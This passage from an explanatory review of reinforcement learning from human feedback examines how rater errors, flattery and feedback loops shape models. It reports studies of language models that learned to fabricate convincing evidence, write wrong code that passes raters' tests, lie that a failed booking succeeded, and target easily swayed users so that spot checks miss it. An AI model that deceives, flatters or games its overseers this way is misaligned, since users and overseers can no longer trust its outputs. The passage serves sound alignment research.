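| Difference in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
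| Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They add that a preference model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward from cases where the agreement was deserved.

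A weak preference in the data can also become a strong one in a policy. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, which implies a score gap of about 0.35. At an optimisation strength of β = 10, that gap multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35. This assumes that a preference model would attribute the whole gap to agreement, though some of it may reflect other qualities of the chosen answers.

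The differences between the datasets are at least as informative as the averages. Chatbot Arena's visitors rate answers to their own questions, and they rewarded agreement most when they had made an invalid moral claim. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about raters who also write the prompts. The support is weak because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, and some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons. But it suggests that developers can change the size of the systematic error by changing how they collect ratings.

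### Raters who approve more wrong answers after training

These studies used fixed answers. During RLHF the answers change, and a policy may get better at making mistakes that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. For the first task, people without time limits determined the true answers.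 For the second, the researchers used a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

The team trained one version of the question-answering model with a preference model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a preference model built from human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few ratings to build a preference model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This resembled how their raters checked code.

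| | Change in share of outputs approved | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific preference model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the models were trained, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The raters did not try less hard, either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

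The raters' comments and the model's outputs show how this happened. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented evidence that people found convincing, such as economic statistics attributed to named researchers. Its wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests, although it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

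This is good evidence that optimising an imperfect score can increase the errors people make, and it directly measures the gap between quick and careful judgments. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect scores caused the problem. The experiment does not show how much of the imperfection came from raters. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific preference model had no time limit, and that preference model may have made its own mistakes.

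Raters also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they used all of it. Given an hour, they might have caught many of the errors. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each, and the results don't show whether errors would become easier or harder to catch as models and raters both improve.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors by applying a probe to the model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly identified the output of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. This probe learned from a generic contrast between true and false statements about being a helpful AI, whereas researchers had fitted the more successful probes described earlier using correct answers to similar questions.

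### Flattery judged by the person it flatters

People often ask chatbots about their own lives, where they have a stake in the answer and there may be no fact to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared eleven models with people on such questions. Across 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average, or about 87% of the time. The gap ranged from 38 to 55 points, according to the news site The Decoder.

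These rates cover only replies that endorsed or criticised the user, and the median model took a clear position on only 885 of the requests. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), and may be blunter than what a friend would say.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only posts where the community had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

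Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, to measure the effects of flattery. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model set up either to endorse or to criticise their behaviour. The table gives the estimated effects of the flattering replies on scales from 1 to 7.

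| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read flattering replies also trusted the source more and often described it as objective or fair. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies labelled as AI lower, but flattery swayed their judgment just as much whichever label they saw.

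The higher quality ratings bear most directly on preference models. A developer who trained on them would reward flattery. The reply had also changed the judgment behind the rating, because people who have just become surer that they were right will tend to think well of whoever told them so. The rating model used so far treats a rater's values and beliefs as fixed while they read. (Whether a policy can learn to exploit this over repeated rounds is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

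However, calling the higher ratings a mistake requires a standard for who was right. In the imagined conflicts, that standard is the verdict of Reddit users, which reflects one community's norms, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid judges to check the models' behaviour. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, and some participants may have been correct to feel reassured. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the harm done by criticism. Finally, Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they measured an incentive for sycophancy but did not test how sycophantic a model trained on them would become.

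### Audits of finished preference models

Other researchers audit preference models by giving them chosen prompts and answers and comparing the scores. An audit can cover far more answers than raters could judge, and it can find a fault before any policy learns to exploit it. But an audit alone can rarely show whether the fault came from the raters.

One possible source is the base model, the language model that developers adapt to make the preference model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open preference models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

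The preference models gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people, including "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, because those answers were hateful. If so, the raters were right to reject the answers, but the models wrongly learned to give low scores to the words themselves.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the base model's influence using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists have sorted by theme. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized by the usual conventions in psychology.

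The base models showed the same difference before any preference training. To compare them on the same footing as preference models, the researchers turned round the formula for the ideal policy, which gives the score, up to a constant, as

(1/β) × ln(probability after / probability before).

They then treated Llama as if it were the result of training Gemma and calculated what each word's score would have been, giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to produce. "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting symbol scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

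The researchers also trained their own preference models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed for the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset mostly removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two public preference models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strongly, though their developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

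If two models trained on the same choices rank the same words differently, at least one has learned something that did not come from the raters. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which assume unlimited comparisons that link all the relevant answers. Real datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so the ranking depends on the base model's associations. One-word answers are an extreme case, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer ones. It is unknown how much the differences inherited from base models affect ordinary advice.

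In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open preference models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the options into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Asking the models to take a particular group's point of view didn't reliably improve the match with that group.

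The conversion to percentages makes these results hard to interpret. Even if two preference models rank the options identically, one with small gaps between its scores will produce nearly even percentages, while one with large gaps will put almost all the weight on a single option. The model with small gaps will then seem to represent groups whose members disagree with one another well. This might partly explain why people with strong political ideologies were among the groups that the models matched worst. The survey respondents were also not the raters who supplied the training data, so a mismatch could come from the choice of raters, the base model or the training.

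Both kinds of audit start with a bias that someone already has in mind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for biases. A language model reads scored answers and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrite answers to change one proposed feature and as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but an AI judge, standing in for people, prefers the answer without it. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations of them and repeats the process.

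Wang and colleagues applied this to the preference model that then led a standard benchmark. On 20 topics they found 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words on questions about politics. More worrying, when users asked about events that had never happened, adding specific invented details raised the score by 2.5 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies that about 93% of raters would choose the invented version, but the AI judge preferred it only 16% of the time.

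Raters seem unlikely to have rewarded triple spaces, so that bias very probably arose in the preference model. But a preference model that rewards invented details may be predicting raters correctly, since Wen and colleagues' raters found fabricated evidence convincing. To tell whether a bias came from the preference model or the raters, someone would have to show the same pairs to people like those who provided the training data. Wang and colleagues used an AI judge because human judgments were too costly.

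### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because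 it sometimes favours agreeable answers. A few days earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A small change of weights could have a large effect. In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. The flattering answer's combined score is 0.1 lower if the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, and 0.2 higher if it has 40%. At β = 20, a policy that starts out choosing the two answers equally often will end up choosing the flattering one 12% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

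OpenAI's tests before release relied on similar feedback. A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

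Unlike the ratings in the laboratory studies, those in this episode came from ordinary people using a real product, which strengthens it as evidence. But several things changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that removed only the thumbs signal. Memory may have had its own effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no change in training.

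OpenAI judged the update against its own published rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and against what it saw in the two days after release, including further user feedback. Users' quick ratings therefore conflicted with the designers' judgment. They probably also conflicted with what many users would have said on reflection, but the company has not published data that would settle this.

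### Engagement against stated preference

Social media companies have more experience training on users' reactions. Their ranking systems mostly learn from behaviour, such as replying to a post or lingering on it, so the training target is revealed preferences. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether Twitter's system showed people what they said they wanted.

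In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that the ranking system would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw the posts mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The same people judged both sets, which were collected at the same moment, so differences between users cannot explain the result. This makes the cause much clearer than in OpenAI's account, although the study did not assign people to one timeline or the other.

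Overall, people valued the posts chosen by the ranking system slightly more than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political posts less than the political posts in the chronological set, by 0.18 standard deviations, and its political posts were also much angrier. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranking system makes people spend more time on the site, so for political content it seems to have favoured what people did over what they said they wanted. This is partly an inference, because the experiments measured time spent on the whole timeline, not on political posts alone.

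The finding does not transfer directly to ratings of chatbot answers, because those are already stated preferences. It is more a reason for caution about quick reactions, since a thumbs-up given in passing may resemble lingering on a post as much as it resembles a considered judgment. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged about twenty posts in a row, which people don't normally do when reading Twitter.

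Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts using that person's answers. The top ten contained less anger and less partisan content than the posts the ranking system chose. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer posts attacking the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some readers may want such attacks even after careful thought, while others would regret having asked for them, and researchers cannot distinguish these readers by asking a single question about each post.

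## Whether repeated rounds of feedback bring the model closer to human values

Developers usually collect more than one round of ratings. They train a policy, ask raters to judge its new outputs, retrain the preference model on the old and new ratings, and train the policy again. More rounds bring the policy closer to raters' values only if the new ratings reveal the important errors.

### What another round corrects

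*RLHF Workflow* (2024) attributes the benefit of repeated rounds to new data that covers outputs unlike those raters have already judged. Suppose a preference model that rewards length gives high scores to ten-page replies to yes-or-no questions, and no rater has seen such replies. Once a policy starts writing them, raters see them in the next round and reject them, and the retrained preference model scores them low.

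Repeated rounds of feedback don't correct an error that raters make every time. If new but similar raters judge the pair from the worked example in round two, they will again prefer the fluent wrong answer in most comparisons.

Selecting for raters' approval can make the flaws they miss more common. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are sound, 40% have a flaw that every rater spots, and 10% have a flaw that no rater spots. If training removes the obvious flaws and leaves the other answers in proportion, the share of sound answers rises from 50% to 83%, but the share with the hidden flaw also rises, from 10% to 17%. Raters now approve of every answer, so further rounds of feedback won't correct the hidden flaw.

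A simple formula shows where such a loop can end up. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for a real system:

next error = λ × current error + c.

Here λ is the share of the current error that survives a round, and c is the error that raters add each round. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, an error that starts at 1 falls to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, and settles at 0.4, where each round removes 0.2 and adds 0.2 back. For any λ below 1, the error settles at c/(1 − λ), which is zero only if c is zero. If λ is 1 or more and c is positive, the error grows without limit.

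Even if each round wiped out all earlier error (λ = 0), an error of 0.2 would remain, because raters would add it again. Developers also can't tell from the size of each improvement where the error will level off. An error that starts at 0.6 and approaches zero falls by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 in the first three rounds, and so does one that starts at 1 and approaches 0.4. The error that raters add each round, c, may also rise as the policy improves. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

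### Experiments with repeated rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their preference models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to having too little data on such high-scoring answers. In each round of feedback, they asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their best current policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new preference models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's outputs less varied, they collected answers from several versions of the policy.

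They also tested whether the improvement came from the new kind of data or only from having more data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, a method that picks the highest-scoring of several answers, and policies from the repeated rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

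This is good evidence that repeated rounds produce answers that raters like better. It can't reveal errors that the crowdworkers share, since they both supplied the training data and judged the answers. Better answers were also harder to tell apart. The final preference model predicted 74% of choices between the early models' answers but only 67% of choices between answers from the repeated rounds. When two answers are close in quality, a shared habit such as a taste for fluency can more easily decide the choice.

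The same project had an error that came from the question put to raters, so even careful raters would have reproduced it in every round. To find dangerous behaviour, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. These comparisons showed what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, and some early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best answer instead.

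Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. As in the single-round experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large preference model stood in for the raters and supplied the true score. It labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds, and much smaller preference models learned from the labels. In the first round, strong optimisation eventually drove the true score below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive under equally strong optimisation if each policy started afresh, and the small models' scores had moved closer to it. Gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design.

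Training on all past comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Policies did best when each round started afresh from the original model. Later rounds don't necessarily repair the damage from earlier ones. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth.

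The same large model labelled the answers and scored the results, so the simulated raters added no error by the experiment's own standard. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested only the part of the error that new labels can remove. The over-optimisation that remained must have had a cause other than rater error. Four rounds may have been too few, or each new policy may have exposed new weaknesses in the retrained preference model.

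More recent work examines how a policy's outputs shape the data for the next round. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models this feedback loop as a game between the policy and the retrained preference model, and proposes a penalty based on how sensitive the preference model is to retraining. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), repeated RLHF substantially suppressed the growth of a bias only in the fifth round, when answer quality also improved more slowly.

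### A system that helps people correct it

In these experiments the policy does nothing to help raters find its faults. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it and helps them do so. In a passage quoted in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Christiano argues that a corrigible system with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still know that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. It would therefore help build successors that fit those preferences better. On this view, developers would only need to get close enough for each version to improve the next. Christiano compares this to a basin of attraction, a region from which a process always moves towards the same end.

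A system like this could reduce the error that raters add. In the worked example, it might attach a note pointing out the mistake in the fluent answer. If 90% of raters then noticed the mistake, the correct answer would win 93% of comparisons instead of 47.5%. But training would have to produce a policy that writes such notes, and it will remove them if raters mark down answers that admit to faults.

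The overseer's judgment must also be sound. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai points out that overseers' preferences may be distorted. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against it, or prefer advisers who agree with them. A system that helps such people get what they want now may not bring them closer to what they would want on reflection. Dai concludes that the argument needs a second basin, around human values themselves, so that people who start with somewhat mistaken values tend to correct them. If that basin exists, other methods that learn values only roughly could rely on it too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

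One reader guessed that the second basin exists for people who are careful enough, because broad principles of good thinking are harder to get wrong than particular values and help expose other mistakes. Dai doubted that humanity would be that careful. Another reader asked whether a series of steps, each acceptable to the people of the time, could lead to an outcome we would be right to reject, such as a population addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre. Nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle the matter.

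The essay that calls the basin a "misleading gloss" compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, although it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Early tests expose leaks and drag, which the builders fix. Later tests reveal nothing more, and the builders need a theory of waves, salt and wear to deal with the remaining dangers. The essay predicts that people will likewise fix the faults they can detect in AI systems, then run out of evidence before they reach faults that appear only when a system has learned much more and reconsidered its aims. Training against each bad behaviour may also teach the system to pass the test without removing the cause of the behaviour.

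The essay calls this route to corrigible, highly capable AI "near guaranteed to fail". That estimate comes from reasoning about hypothetical designs, a method the essay says can err in either direction. Its narrower point about the loop's reliance on people's corrections is more secure, since the loop stops when people can't find anything to correct.

### Feedback about the feedback

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, would let people correct how a system interprets ratings. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* starts from the problem that nobody can write down a perfect score for what people want. A system could learn the score from people instead, but someone must specify how it learns and may get that wrong too. Demski therefore wants people to be able to correct the system at every level, including its answers, how it interprets ratings, and how it learns to interpret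 them. People can comment on only so many levels, so lessons from one must carry over to the others.

He also wants feedback to be reinterpretable, meaning that the system can revise what it infers from a rating. If developers discovered that fluency sways their raters, such a system could go back over old votes and discount those that fluency explains, whereas ordinary retraining would keep giving them full weight.

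Demski argues that people must be able to correct the whole process, including the part that interprets their corrections. Adding a second system to oversee the first would not be enough, because nobody would oversee the second. He acknowledges that this is circular, since the system's hypotheses would include claims about which hypotheses to trust, and its confidence in a hypothesis could depend on that same hypothesis. He writes that it is "quite unclear" how the system should update such beliefs.

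Even if that problem were solved, someone would still have to notice that fluency sways raters and be right to call it an error. Because such a correction changes the meaning of many ratings at once, a mistaken one does more harm than a mistaken rating, but a sound one repairs just as many ratings. People may also find it easier to recognise a general bias than to catch every error it causes.

### Learning processes that a system can rig

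If people can keep correcting a learning process, the system that is learning may also be able to influence it. Stuart Armstrong analysed this danger in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, which considers an agent that learns which of several reward functions is the right one while it acts. The process is unbiased if the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected final probability of each reward function. Later work calls a biased process "riggable".

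If its learning process is biased, an agent may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could be learning. One reader of the essay illustrated this with an agent that can either give someone heroin or ask first.

| | Reward function learned if the person takes the drug | Reward function learned if the person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Give heroin without asking | 5 | −1 |
| Ask first | 7 | 1 |

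Asking scores 2 more than not asking in both columns. But if the agent gives the drug without asking, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns the reward function in the left column. If it asks, the person says no and it learns the one in the right column. The agent therefore compares 5 for not asking with 1 for asking, and gives the drug.

The reader suggested that the agent should choose by its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards, as early work on learning from human preferences seems to do. Armstrong replied that the estimate itself depends on what the agent has done. In RLHF, the suggestion gives partial protection because the preference model stays fixed while the policy trains, so changing what the next preference model will learn doesn't raise the policy's reward in that round. But an answer that changes raters' minds as they read it can get a higher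 score immediately, as flattering replies did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) adds uninfluenceability, a stricter standard than unriggability. What an uninfluenceable process learns depends entirely on background facts about the environment. The paper warns that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a difficulty for Demski's proposal, and for repeated feedback in general, because both depend on people being free to revise their corrections as they go.

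### When preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. In its main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a believer who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 by his standards at the time, and each later one +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by both standards, because Bob at first wants never to see such material, even if he were to become a believer, and after the change always wants to see it.

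Periodically retraining the preference model may not reverse the change, because Bob, now converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, including these five.

| Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
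| Those the person ends up with | Objections from before the change don't count |
| Those the person starts with | The system may lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on them |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must decide which set that is |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the rule that counts only final preferences, because people judge an output after seeing it. They also propose a cautious rule that lets a system act only if every version of the person would prefer its actions to having no system. In many cases, including Bob's, the system would do nothing under this rule.

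Ratings can't show which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could also fit a case where the influence seems desirable, such as a student who dislikes a demanding course at first but is later glad to have taken it. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

Even if people's preferences stay the same, repeated training can exploit those who are easily swayed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A safety-trained model that had behaved well in almost all their tests learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot's booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure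 and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged only them. A random check of 100 conversations would miss this group entirely about 13% of the time. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

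The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking once the filter stopped it from lying about success.

The users were language models following instructions, so the 2% is an assumption rather than an estimate of how many real people respond this way. Targeting also requires information about who is judging. A deployed chatbot often has this information about its users, but a policy in training usually has none about paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy can then exploit raters only in ways that work on average.

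### How a loop can lock in random errors

A feedback loop can mislead people even if nobody manipulates them and all their own errors are random. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who each estimate a quantity from noisy observations. An AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier belief, so they count that belief twice and become too confident. The system then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on.

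The outcome depends on the product

number of people × the system's trust in each person × each person's trust in the system,

where a trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. If the product is at most 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of that is zero. In the simulations above this threshold, every run settled on a false value. With 100 people, it is enough for both kinds of trust to be slightly above 0.1.

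Above the threshold, each pass through the loop amplifies people's earlier beliefs, so random errors in the first few observations outweigh everything people see later. These errors would normally average out as data accumulate, but here they last and everyone comes to share them. Qiu and colleagues caution that large groups don't automatically exceed the threshold, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Their model also leaves out corrective forces such as fact-checking.

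They also simulated 100 agents, all played by a small language model, that held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions became more uniform and moved towards one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority.

Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and found that the trend in variety turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole year, though, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures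 showed a loss, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. A loss of variety also doesn't necessarily mean more error, since people who learn the same fact will agree more.

### Whether agreement counts as convergence

A preference model and its raters can come to agree because the model moves, because the raters move, or both. Suppose that on some question the raters start at 0 and the model at 1. In each round the model moves half of the way towards the raters, and the raters move a tenth of the way towards the model. The gap shrinks by 60% a round and soon nearly disappears, with the two meeting at about 0.17. If the raters also moved half of the way, the two would meet at 0.5. Either way the model ends up predicting the ratings perfectly, so we can't tell from its accuracy how far the raters have moved.

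This counts as convergence if we measure it by predictive accuracy. Whether the model has converged on the raters' values depends on why the raters changed their minds. If the system pointed out a fact they had missed, they may have moved towards their considered preferences, and 0.17 may be a better answer than 0. If they would have followed the system wherever it started, the agreement mostly reflects its starting point. Raters with the authority to decide may also change their minds, but they lose the independence Coyne requires if the system they are judging controls what they hear.

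Researchers could tell some of these cases apart by assigning two similar groups of raters to systems that start from opposite views. If each group ends up near its own system's starting point, the system has shifted the raters' views. If the groups end up in the same place, the systems' starting views probably didn't move them. Both groups could still be wrong, because a shared weakness, such as a liking for flattery, could lead them to the same mistake. A third group that uses no system would show how much the other two had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

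## Raters assisted by AI, and written principles in place of ratings

More rounds of feedback don't remove an error that raters keep making. Developers could instead improve the judgments by giving raters AI systems that gather facts, check details and raise objections. Or they could write down the standards they want a model to follow and train it on that text.

### Three ways to assist a rater

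*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit. A model trained on people's judgments would copy their mistakes, and waiting to see how each system performs would take about ten years per result. To add some invented details, suppose the proposals for a rail line and a bus network each run to hundreds of pages, and the rail proposal leaves out the cost of a tunnel. Most raters would miss the omission.

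Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification. A person choosing between designs, for example, asks several copies of an AI model which design serves more people, what each costs and what could go wrong. The copies' answers may depend on smaller questions, such as construction and maintenance costs. The person weighs the answers and picks a design. The model then learns to predict this choice, and copies of the improved model help the person in the next cycle. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating a very large team of copies of that person.

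The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, even if only by 10%. For the results to approach considered preferences, the questions must also split into parts the person can judge well, and the person must combine the answers in a way they would endorse on reflection. The person applies their own values when combining the answers, for example when deciding how much extra spending a night service for shift workers is worth. Nobody writes that trade-off down, so the model has to learn it from the person's decisions.

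Errors in the smaller answers carry into the larger ones. If an answer is right only when all three of its parts are, and each part is right 99% of the time, accuracy falls to 97% after one level, 91% after two and 76% after three. Christiano and colleagues found only a slight loss at each deeper level, but they used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Omissions may be harder to catch than wrong answers. If the person never asks who travels at night, the model learns to compare designs without considering night travel, and later cycles repeat the omission.

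Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to preference models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which developers want to train an agent to design transit systems. They first use ordinary ratings to train other agents for narrow jobs, such as checking a budget or summarising who would use each route. A person reads these agents' reports before rating complete designs. A preference model learns from the assisted ratings, and developers use it to train the design agent. That agent can later help people rate something larger, such as a national transport plan.

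Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. They write that a model with enough capacity and unlimited data "from the right distribution" would learn the correct reward. This is true only if the assisted ratings express what the person intends. Suppose the raters who trained the budget checker rewarded tidy accounts. The checker may then approve the rail proposal despite the missing tunnel, the person may rate it highly, and the next agent may learn that such omissions earn high ratings. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate this way or developers can reduce them, for instance by training agents to look for them.

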